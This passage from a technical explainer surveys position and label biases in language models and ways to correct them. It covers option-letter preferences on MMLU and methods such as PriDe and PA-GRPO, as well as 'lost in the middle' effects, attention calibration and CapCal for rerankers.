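Guo and Yuan found that chat training could make collapse more common. On AG News, with label words that suited the topics, LLaDA collapsed in 11 of 45 conditions before chat training and in 26 of 45 after it. Different pre-training had a larger effect. A newer diffusion model, iLLaDA, trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens instead of LLaDA's 2.3 trillion, never collapsed on "positive" and "negative". But with "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, it answered "unsafe" for every text in all 51 conditions with at least four worked examples, whereas LLaDA still distinguished some of the texts. The two models differ in data, scale and training procedure, so we cannot tell from this comparison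 which difference removed one bias and which introduced the other.

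## Multiple-choice questions: a preference for certain letters

In a multiple-choice test, the labels are the option letters, and a model's prior over "A", "B", "C" and "D" can bias its answers just as a prior over "Positive" and "Negative" biases a classification. Unlike those labels, the letters have a fixed order. Option A is almost always listed first, so a preference for the letter A is hard to distinguish from a preference for the first option.

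### Moving the correct answer

Putting the correct answer at the same letter in every question can expose either preference. A model with neither preference would score the same wherever the correct answer was placed. Zheng and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
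|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When the correct answer was always placed at A, Llama 30B scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had beaten it by 14 points with the options in their original order. The models favoured different letters. Llama 30B did best when the correct answer was A, Falcon when it was D, and GPT-3.5 when it was C.

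For each model, the average of the four scores is close to the score on the original order, so the total score on a benchmark with a balanced key does not reveal the problem. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found the same agreement with newer models and 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. They swapped the correct option with the one in the target position and left the other two in place. Some of the models tended to avoid D. They point out that the test cannot show whether those models avoid the letter or the last position.

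### Letter or place

Separating a preference for a letter from a preference for a position requires prompts in which the two vary independently. Zheng and colleagues ran two such experiments and measured the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the possible correct letters. In one, they shuffled the letters, for instance to B, D, A, C, so that any letter could appear in any position. If the bias came from position, it would now affect all letters equally and the standard deviation would shrink. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it barely fell, from 5.5 to 5.1 points.

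In the other experiment, they removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out the option it chose. The spread fell to 1.0, which suggests the letters were the main cause. For open-weight models, they compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. Across all 20 models, the average spread on MMLU fell from 12.4 to 6.0. Some models kept most of their spread. For example, Llama 30B's fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, so it seems to have preferred certain positions.

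Removing the letters is a poor general remedy, because the model then has to be scored in a different way. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, removing them lowered average accuracy by 7.0 points with no worked examples in the prompt, but raised it by 4.0 points with five. Other symbols didn't reliably help either. The digits 1 to 4 lowered GPT-3.5's spread on MMLU to 3.8, but letters in brackets raised it to 8.1.

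Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They asked every question twice, once normally and once with something reversed, and counted how often the model chose different content. The table illustrates the three reversed versions with a question whose options are normally A Paris, B Lyon, C Nice and D Lille, and gives the share of MMLU questions on which each version changed the answer.

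| What changes | Options as printed | PaLM 2 | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | D Paris, C Lyon, B Nice, A Lille | 15.9% | 19.0% | 24.2% |
| Place only | D Lille, C Nice, B Lyon, A Paris | 25.6% | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| Both | A Lille, B Nice, C Lyon, D Paris | 32.1% | 36.3% | 28.8% |

In 17 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks, changing an option's position altered more of these three models' answers than changing its letter. Three Llama 2 chat models showed no consistent pattern.

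The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measures. Wei and colleagues count every changed answer, including switches between nearly equal options that favour no position and so cancel out in the spread. A likely interpretation is that moving the options changed more of GPT-3.5's answers, while the letters biased them more consistently. The two groups also used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

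### How PriDe estimates the prior

If the letters keep their usual order, a correction doesn't need to know which of the two preferences it is removing. PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, treats them as a single prior over letters. It starts from the assumption that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two factors:

P(letter i) = prior(i) × belief(content shown at i) / Z

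The belief is the probability the model would give that content if letters and positions had no effect, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can observe only the left side of the equation. To separate the factors on the right, PriDe runs the model on the same question with its options in every rotation, so that each content appears under each letter exactly once.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a given letter, PriDe then averages the log-probabilities over the rotations. Every content has contributed its belief once, so the belief terms add up to the same total for A as for B, C or D. The Z terms are also the same for every letter. Only the prior still differs:

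average of log P(letter i) = log prior(i) + constant

A softmax over these averages removes the constant and gives the prior. The procedure doesn't need an answer key.

Suppose that, on a two-option question, a model has a prior of 0.7 for the letter A and 0.3 for B, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the answer "Paris" and 0.4 to "Lyon".

1. With Paris at A, the products are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for A and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for B. Dividing by their sum gives A a probability of 0.778, and the model answers Paris.
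2. With Lyon at A, the products are 0.28 for A and 0.18 for B, which gives A 0.609. The model still answers A, so its answer is now Lyon.
3. Averaging logarithms is the same as taking a geometric mean. For A it is √(0.778 × 0.609) = 0.688, and for B it is √(0.222 × 0.391) = 0.295. Normalised, these give 0.7 and 0.3, the prior we started with.
4. Dividing the second order's probabilities by the prior gives 0.609 / 0.7 = 0.87 for Lyon and 0.391 / 0.3 = 1.30 for Paris. After normalising, Paris has 0.6, and the model answers Paris in both orders.

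An ordinary average of 0.778 and 0.609 would have given a prior of 0.693, which is close but not exact.

Asking every question in every rotation would take many runs, so PriDe does it only for a small sample, usually 5% of the questions. It averages the priors from that sample and divides the model's answer probabilities for the remaining questions by that average. Each remaining question needs only one run. Contextual calibration uses the same division, but PriDe estimates the prior from real questions instead of "N/A".

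### PriDe compared with averaging over orders

An alternative is to run every question with every rotation of the options and average each answer's probability across the runs. In the Paris example, Paris averages (0.778 + 0.391) / 2 = 0.585, which is enough to make it the chosen answer in either order. With four options, this method takes four runs per question. PriDe with a 5% sample averages 1.15 runs per question, since 5% of the questions take four runs and 95% take one.

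Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, without worked examples in the prompt. The spread averaged about 11 points over their 20 models. PriDe cut it by 5.6 points and averaging over rotations cut it by 8.6, so PriDe achieved about two thirds of the reduction with 5% of the extra computation. Accuracy rose by only 1.3 points with PriDe, compared with 5.7 with averaging. Raising the sample to 40% of the questions increased PriDe's accuracy gain to 2.9 points but required 2.2 runs per question.

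The difference in accuracy arises because averaging over rotations both removes bias and combines the model's somewhat different predictions from four orderings of the options, much as a vote would. This can change even confident answers, whereas PriDe mostly changes answers about which the model was unsure. On MMLU, PriDe changed 11.8% of Llama 30B's answers, while averaging over rotations changed 24.6%. Of the answers PriDe changed, 31% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong option to another. Such a small accuracy gain is to be expected, since PriDe removes bias without adding knowledge.

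PriDe can also increase bias in a model that had little to begin with. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 70B's spread rose from 2.3 points to 5.2. The prior transferred fairly well between subjects, but accuracy dropped slightly when the subjects were very different, and Zheng and colleagues advise estimating it again when the kind of question changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not supply token probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues approximated each distribution with 100 sampled answers, which removes PriDe's computational advantage.

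### When one prior is not enough

The derivation assumes that the model's belief in an option does not depend on the option's position, that the prior does not depend on how the options' contents are arranged, and that one average prior applies to every question. The third assumption, which other forms of prior calibration share, is the easiest to doubt.

Ok and colleagues tested PriDe on their 41 models and found that it fixes only part of the problem. Moving the correct answer from a model's worst letter to its best changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average before the correction and by 9.6 after it. But answers still changed with the order of the options on about as many questions as before, because PriDe made some answers stable and others unstable. The order also affected which model scored higher on a benchmark for 15.4% of pairs of models, both before and after PriDe. If the three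 assumptions held exactly, dividing out the prior would have made each answer the same in every order, except for ties. Ok and colleagues do not determine how much of the remaining instability comes from a poor estimate of the prior and how much from preferences that vary by question. They also mention that *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* had found that PriDe reduced the spread on average but worsened other measures of bias.

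Asking each question in two orders removes more of the instability. Wei and colleagues multiply each answer's probability in the normal order by its probability in the reversed order and choose the answer with the largest product. In the Paris example, Paris gets 0.778 × 0.391 = 0.304 and Lyon gets 0.222 × 0.609 = 0.135. This cancels the prior without having to estimate it, because each answer appears once under each letter.

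With four options, reversing the order cancels only some letter preferences. It swaps A with D and B with C. If a model's preference declines steadily from A to D, each answer gets either one favoured and one disfavoured letter or two middling ones, so the preference cancels. If the model prefers the outer letters A and D to the inner ones, an answer at A moves to D and is favoured both times. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the models' logits. The product completely removed the steady decline but left the preference for outer letters in place, whereas PriDe largely removed both.

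On the models' own preferences, multiplying over the two orders reduced the gap between best and worst letter to 8.2 points, slightly lower than with PriDe. It also stabilized the answers on about a third of the questions where they had changed with the order, and lowered the share of unstable rankings to 10.6%. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so many of the newly stable answers were wrong. Applying PriDe before the multiplication narrowed the gap to 5.3 points, which makes the combination a sensible choice when two runs per question are practical.

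Wei and colleagues also tried a one-run correction, which divides each letter's probability by how often the model chose that letter on about 200 other questions. On MathQA, a set of five-option arithmetic problems, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 9.6 points with the contents reversed, three times the gain from multiplying over two orders. But this only took accuracy from 12.8% to 22.4%, and guessing would get about 20%.

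For models that return only text, one suggested method is to ask each question with the options in both orders and use the second answer whenever the first is the letter the model favours. With the option contents reversed, this raised all six models' scores on MMLU, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. It lowered all six models' scores on Winogrande, where each question has only two options, and PaLM 2 lost 5.8 points there.

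### Larger models, reasoning and other languages

Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models by moving the correct answer to each letter in turn. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst letter. The first three columns of figures use MMLU in English. The last column uses questions translated into Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with reasoning, and averages the gaps across the four languages.

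| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Reasoning first, no examples | Reasoning first, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
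| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased, but the trend is weak above the smallest model, which was clearly the worst. When answering directly without examples, both DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B.

With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy dropped by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Without the examples the drop was 15.3 points, so most of the bias came from the examples. They also widened the gap for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2. One possible cause is that some letters were correct more often than others in the examples, which would make this a case of the majority label bias that Zhao and colleagues described in GPT-3.

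Reasoning before answering had a more consistent effect than model size. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap for six of the eight models and left none above 5.1 points. GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6, but rose to 8.1 when the prompt also included five examples with written reasoning. The effect seems to depend on how well a model reasons, since the same instruction had done little for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning before each answer, and the gap shrank further. DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to remove, and it was less accurate with thinking on than off. Li and colleagues call thinking models nearly immune to the bias, but on multiple-choice questions they tested only these two, both from one company.

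Reasoning did not produce the same evenness in other languages. The gap for Qwen3-32B was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic. Qwen3-30B had a gap of 27.5 points in Japanese, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 in Chinese but only 4.1 in Spanish. The 1,425 questions in each language are enough to rule out chance as the cause of the large gaps, but not of differences of a point or two. Neither a model's size nor its English result predicts where such a gap will appear, so anyone using a model in another language has to test it in that language.

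When a capable model reasons before answering English questions, it shows little letter bias for PriDe to correct. PriDe would also have little effect, because once the reasoning has named an option, the model probably gives the matching letter a probability close to one, and dividing by a prior seldom changes the answer. Explicit correction remains useful where a small model has to answer in a single token, where worked examples skew the letters, or where long reasoning would be too slow or expensive. If a single answer matters, asking again with the options reversed is still a useful check that takes only one more query, because a model can be equally accurate across letters and still change individual answers when the options are reordered.

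### Training on reordered options

A model can also be trained on the same questions with their options in different orders. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* argues that adding shuffled copies is not enough, because training treats each copy as an unrelated question. The paper modifies GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above their average.

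Suppose a model always answers a question correctly when the options are in one order and incorrectly when they are in another. Ordinary GRPO compares each answer only with others from the same order, which all have the same score, so the question provides no training signal. The permutation-aware version, PA-GRPO, compares each answer with the average across five orders (the four rotations and the full reversal). Correct answers then score above average and incorrect ones below, which pushes the model towards answering correctly in both orders.

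PA-GRPO also adds a point to answers that match the most common choice in the pool and subtracts one from the rest. Because a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a wrong answer that agrees with the majority scores the same as a right answer that doesn't, apart from small terms for length and format. The training could in principle make a model consistently wrong, but the test results give no sign that it did so overall.

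The paper trained three models on questions from MMLU's training set and tested them on all 24 orders of each test question's answer options. Consistency is the share of those orders for which the model gives its most common answer. The main comparison is between an untrained model that answers directly and a trained model that reasons first, so it overstates the benefit of training. A separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct allows a fairer comparison. Each cell gives accuracy, then consistency, in percent. TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU, and GPQA is a set of very hard science questions.

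| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | TinyMMLU | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 54.2, 68.9 | 27.3, 40.0 | 73.0, 82.5 |
| PriDe | 59.7, 69.5 | 31.0, 49.1 | 79.1, 83.0 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 62.4, 74.3 | 24.5, 53.9 | 84.6, 84.2 |
| PA-GRPO, direct answer | 66.5, 77.9 | 31.0, 54.1 | 86.5, 89.9 |
| PA-GRPO, reasoning first | 67.9, 81.9 | 32.1, 57.2 | 89.3, 92.9 |

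PriDe barely changed consistency on two of the three tests, which fits what Ok and colleagues found about unstable answers. PA-GRPO with direct answers scored 5 to 8 points higher than PriDe on consistency in each test. Reasoning alone, with no training, also gave more consistent answers than PriDe on all three, but it made the model less accurate on GPQA.

Some of the advantage of training comes from rewarding correct answers rather than from how it handles option order, because models flip less on questions they can answer. Ordinary GRPO reached 77.9% consistency on TinyMMLU and 92.1% on ARC-Challenge, so the changes specific to PA-GRPO added 4.0 and 0.8 points, respectively. Training with all 24 orders instead of five raised the accuracy of the majority answer on TinyMMLU from 75% to 77%, but took nearly five times the computation.

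The gap between training and PriDe was narrower for a larger model on hard questions. On GPQA, PriDe raised the consistency of Qwen3-32B from 59.9% to 73.1%, while PA-GRPO raised it to 75.1%. On TinyMMLU, PriDe lowered it from 86.0% to 84.1%, while PA-GRPO raised it to 91.8%. The paper also tested PIF, which fine-tunes a model on constructed wrong examples to strengthen the link between each letter and its content. With Qwen3-32B on TinyMMLU, PIF reached 92.0%, about the same as PA-GRPO, but it barely changed the consistency of Llama 3.1 8B, which ended at 69.1%.

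After training, the Llama model was still somewhat more sensitive to an option's position than to its letter. On ARC-Challenge, its consistency was 95.6% when only the options' letters changed and 91.9% when only their positions did. Its accuracy in these two unusual formats was about 81%, compared with 89.3% when the letters were in their normal order. GPT-3.5 Turbo also lost accuracy when Zheng and colleagues scrambled its letters, so the drop may be due more to the awkward prompt than to a limit of the training.

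## Long prompts and ranked lists: a preference for certain positions

Multiple-choice options are short and close together, but thousands of words can separate the first and last documents in a long prompt. Many applications depend on such prompts. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to a question and puts them in the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. In reranking, a model sorts a list of search results by relevance. A document's position in the prompt can affect how much the model uses it or how high the model ranks it.

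### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *Lost in the Middle*. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarises their two experiments. In the first, models answered questions using a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers varied that document's position. In the second, models had to find the value stored under a given key in a long data file. Accuracy was highest when the relevant text was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. No model used all positions equally well. Li and colleagues put the drop for GPT-3.5 at more than 20 percentage points.

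The U-shaped pattern does not always hold. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long prompts, placed the relevant text at six evenly spaced depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text. Some, such as Llama 3, still favoured the beginning, but in long prompts accuracy was often higher for text in the middle than at the start.

### How much of the bias remains

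Li and colleagues gave 20 documents at a time to the eight models from their multiple-choice tests, with the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th document. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy without extended thinking at its best and worst positions.

| Model | Average | Arabic | Chinese | English | Spanish |
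|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

These gaps are far smaller than the 20 points reported for GPT-3.5, and some may be due to chance. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst of five scores, so random variation alone would produce one. If a tenth of a model's answers changed at random between any two positions, we would expect a gap of about 2.3 points with 500 questions, and most of the English gaps are hardly larger. Most of the models did worse with the answer in the middle than at either end, which is better evidence that some bias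 remains than the size of the gaps.

Li and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks as models grow, but only the smallest model has a clearly larger gap than the others. DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap as the far smaller Qwen3-8B.

Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test. Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues used documents returned by a search for the question. A model can pick out the relevant document more easily when the other 19 are unrelated. The small gaps are also weak evidence about prompts as long as those in HELMET.

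Accuracy was more even across positions when DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 used their thinking modes. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in about 25 of them and had missed the most relevant document in about 18. They found no clear reason for the rest. They chose the questions by how many of the five positions led to a correct answer, so the analysis explains why thinking improved accuracy but not why it made accuracy more even.

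### Why the architecture favours early text

Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the prompt and update it in a series of layers. The attention part of a layer updates each token's vector using a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. The weights add up to one and depend on the content. In "The cat that the dogs chased was tired", for instance, the update for "was" may give "cat" a large weight because "cat" is its subject.

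In most language models, a causal mask sets the weight of every later token to zero. The vector for "cat" can therefore affect the vector for "was", but not the other way round. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could simply copy that token from the text during training.

The mask gives early tokens an advantage that grows with the number of layers. Suppose a prompt has three tokens and each token divides its attention equally between itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, token 1's vector still contains only token 1, token 2's vector is half token 1 and half token 2, and token 3's vector is one third of each token. The next layer updates token 3's vector by averaging these three vectors, all of which contain token 1. The table shows the resulting composition of token 3's vector.

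| Layers | Share from token 1 | Share from token 2 | Share from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the paper behind the MIT News report mentioned earlier, proves more generally that with a causal mask, the bias towards early positions increases with depth, whatever the text means. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) makes a similar argument by treating the mask as a network of one-way links between tokens. In real models, the bias towards the first token grows more slowly than the example suggests, because each layer also carries a token's own vector forward and the attention weights depend on content.

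Models also favour the end of a prompt, which the mask cannot explain. Positional encodings, which mark each token's position, may be part of the reason. Some strengthen the links between nearby tokens, so the model favours recent text when it starts its answer. According to MIT News, such encodings can counteract the bias towards the beginning, though their effect weakens as layers are added. A model may also learn from its training data that openings and endings matter most. A U shape could result from the mask biasing the model towards the beginning while the encodings and the data bias it towards the end.

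The remedies that follow from this analysis are a different mask, fewer layers or different encodings. All of them change the model's design, so they are of little use to someone who already has a trained model. Removing layers also makes a model less powerful, as *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* points out.

### Whether the bias is unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove that a bias towards early text is unavoidable in any model with a causal mask. They add up the attention that each position receives from itself and from all later positions. If every token divides its attention equally, position j in a prompt of n tokens receives in each layer

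1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

With three tokens, the totals are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Wu and colleagues state that the total always falls from one position to the next, however the model distributes its attention. Their proof of this step works for equal attention but not in general. If token 2 gives almost all its attention to itself, and token 3 gives almost all its attention to token 2, then token 2 receives a total of about 2 and token 1 receives about 1. A model with a causal mask can therefore still favour later text, as many of the models in HELMET did.

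Their theorem on early bias shows only that if a model's output depends on the position of the tokens, some reordering will change the output. That is true of any model that distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Despite its name, the theorem does not show that a model must favour the first of 20 documents.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. They put the number in each of eight sentences in turn and found that an exponential decay curve fitted the results well (R² = 0.89). This is evidence that position affected anchoring in older models given short prompts, but the researchers did not test whether models favour certain documents.

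Their analysis of the cost of a correction is more useful. With n documents, averaging the probabilities of each answer over every possible order takes n! runs, which for 20 documents is about 2.4 quintillion. Averaging over k random orders instead leaves an expected error of at most

C / √k

where C is the standard deviation of the answer's probability across orders. C cannot exceed 0.5, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, ten orders leave an error of 0.16, 100 orders leave 0.05, and it takes 2,500 to reach 0.01. (Wu and colleagues put the last figure at about 10,000, which does not match their formula.) If C is only 0.1, ten orders reduce the error to about 0.03. The number of orders does not grow with the number of documents, so a rough correction is affordable even for a long list. But it still multiplies the cost of reading the prompt by ten.

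Averaging over all orders takes a factorial number of runs, but a simple bias can be corrected exactly with far fewer. If the bias depends only on a document's own position and adds to its score, 20 rotations are enough for 20 documents, as with the rotations in PriDe. The full set of orders is necessary only when the bias also depends on how the other documents are arranged.

Sorting the documents alphabetically before the model reads them gives the same answer for every input order in a single run. The system would pass any permutation test, but the model would still favour whichever document came first alphabetically. Consistent answers therefore do not prove that a system has no position bias.

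### Attention calibration

Whoever runs the model can also correct its attention without changing the order of the documents. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2023 experiment with Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model, and examined its errors when the answer was in the tenth of 20 documents. The wrong replies shared more of their distinctive words with the first document than with the others, even after the researchers shuffled the list and a different document came first.

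On average, documents near the beginning and end of the prompt received more attention than those in the middle, and this U-shaped pattern remained when the documents were shuffled. In 74% of the wrong replies, the document the reply most resembled was among the ten that received the most attention. But a document containing the answer received more attention when placed tenth in the prompt than other documents did in that position. The model had apparently detected the document's relevance, but position had a greater effect on attention.

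Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat attention as a sum:

attention(document, position) = relevance(document) + bias(position) + noise

If the formula is right, a position that gets more attention than another for one document should get more for every document. This held in 83% of comparisons. A document that gets more attention than another in one position should also get more in every position, which held in 72%. Chance would give 50% in both cases, so the formula is a reasonable approximation but leaves out some of what determines attention.

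The correction has three steps:

1. Place a dummy document in each position in turn and record how much attention it receives. Its relevance is constant, so any differences come from the positions.
2. Subtract the dummy's attention from the attention that the real document receives in the same position.
3. Adjust the model's attention while it writes the answer, so that it follows these corrected values.

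Suppose the first, middle and last documents receive attention scores of 10, 6 and 8, and the dummy receives 9, 3 and 7 in the same positions. Subtracting the dummy's scores gives corrected scores of 1, 3 and 1, so the middle document ranks as the most relevant even though it received the least attention.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the corrected scores by using them to rank documents when the document containing the answer was in the middle of the list. The table shows how often that document ranked in the top three.

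| Ranking method | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 15% |
| Uncorrected attention | 36% | 21% |
| Asking the model whether each document is relevant | 55% | 40% |
| Probability of the question, given each document | 69% | 58% |
| Corrected attention | 74% | 68% |

Uncorrected attention was barely better than a random choice, but it was the best of the four methods once the bias was subtracted. Vicuna's attention evidently distinguished the relevant document, although the model often failed to use it. The full correction, including the third step, raised accuracy on questions from the same dataset by up to 15 percentage points. This improvement is stronger evidence that attention causes the errors than the U shape alone, which is a correlation and could have another cause.

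### Equal attention for every block of text

An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, which a search program compares with the vector of a query. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, studied documents that contain several unrelated texts, as a newspaper page does. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles in different orders and measured the similarity between the whole document's vector and the vector of each article on its own. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

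In German documents with three articles, the model mGTE gave the first article a similarity of 0.94 and the other two 0.43 each. In English the difference was smaller, with similarities of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64. A search for the last article's topic would therefore be less likely to find the document than a search for the first article's topic.

The two models tested, mGTE and jina-v3, are encoders without a causal mask, so every token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Wu and colleagues name this design as a way to avoid a bias towards early text, but the first article still had an advantage in both models, possibly because of their training.

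When mGTE computed a document's vector, its attention was concentrated near the beginning of the text. Schuhmacher and colleagues divide the text into blocks of, for example, 128 tokens and give every block the same total attention, while keeping the proportions within each block. Suppose one block has two tokens with attention of 0.4 and 0.2, and another has two with 0.3 and 0.1. Changing the block totals from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each gives the tokens 0.33 and 0.17 in the first block and 0.375 and 0.125 in the second.

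This takes two runs per document, whereas Hsieh and colleagues' method takes one run per position to estimate the bias. But the two-run method would not suit question answering, where a relevant document should receive more attention than the rest. Equal attention is a sensible default for an embedding model because it usually processes a document before anyone has asked a question.

The correction greatly reduced the advantage of the first article when all the articles were in one language. In documents that began in another language and continued in English, it overcorrected, and the later English articles became better represented than the first. The model also favours English, and its preference for the first position had partly offset this until the correction reduced it. Schuhmacher and colleagues measured only the similarity of vectors, so it remains unclear how much the correction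 would improve actual searches.

### Subtracting a position prior from a ranking

In listwise reranking, a model reads a query and a numbered list of search results and writes the numbers in order of relevance, such as "[4] > [2] > [1]". It may prefer certain numbers regardless of the text beside them. In *Learning from Emptiness*, Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026) correct this with CapCal, a method similar to contextual calibration. They keep the query and the numbers but replace every result with the same sentence, "This is a placeholder".

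A number such as "10" may take more tokens than "9", so CapCal multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a number and of the bracket that closes it. It then calculates a score for each result still to be ranked:

score(i) = P(i) − α × (P_empty(i) − 1/m)

Here P(i) is the probability of result i in the real list, P_empty(i) is its probability in the empty list, and m is the number of results left. A model without a position bias would give each remaining result a probability of 1/m in the empty list, so the correction would change nothing.

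Suppose three results have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the real list and 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 in the empty one. With α at 0.8, the scores are

- 0.5 − 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.333) = 0.29
- 0.4 − 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.333) = 0.47
- 0.1 − 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.333) = 0.25

and the second result takes first place.

CapCal sets α in proportion to the entropy of the real probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain and low when it is confident. If the model had given one result a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, α would have fallen from 0.8 to about 0.1. The reasoning is that position bias has the most influence when the text does not clearly favor one result.

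Lv and colleagues measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a model puts relevant results nearer the top of its first ten. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, CapCal raised the average from 49.9 to 54.9 on five web-search test sets and from 29.7 to 35.6 on five specialised ones. Qwen2.5-7B gained less, from 66.0 to 66.2 and from 39.5 to 41.6. They claim gains of more than 10 points on several test sets, but their main table has only one gain of that size, on a collection of arguments where Qwen3-0.6B rose from 11.0 to 24.5.

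Removing a position bias from a reranker can also remove useful information. A simpler search program has usually sorted the list already, so results near the top are more likely to be relevant, and a preference for them is partly justified. On DL23, one of the web-search sets, Qwen3-0.6B scored 54.6 with the results in their original order and 43.6 with them shuffled. CapCal raised these scores to 57.6 and 52.6, so in this case it improved the ranking overall even when the list was already sorted.

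Lv and colleagues compared CapCal with permutation self-consistency, which averages the rankings from ten shuffled lists. With Qwen3-0.6B, CapCal scored higher on nine of the ten test sets, and averaging made the ranking worse than no correction on four. Shuffling discards the original order along with the bias, which may explain why averaging worked less well for this small model. With Qwen3-8B, the methods were closer, and CapCal scored higher on six of the ten sets. CapCal needs one extra run, while averaging needs ten full rankings.

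The choice of placeholder matters more than Lv and colleagues suggest. They tried eight on Qwen3-0.6B, including a single space, random text and a copy of the first result, and concluded that all of them improved the ranking. This is true on four of the five web-search sets, but on DL23 six placeholders lowered the score, and the single space reduced it from 54.6 to 50.5. As with "N/A" in classification, anyone using the method should test the placeholder on some real queries first.

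### Calibration compared with reordered training data

Lv and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on ranking examples with shuffled lists. RankZephyr, which is based on the larger model Zephyr, was trained with the same data-level fix. The table directly compares the scores from this fine-tuning and from CapCal on DL22, another web-search set.

| Model | Without CapCal | With CapCal |
|---|---|---|
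| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.6 | 54.6 |
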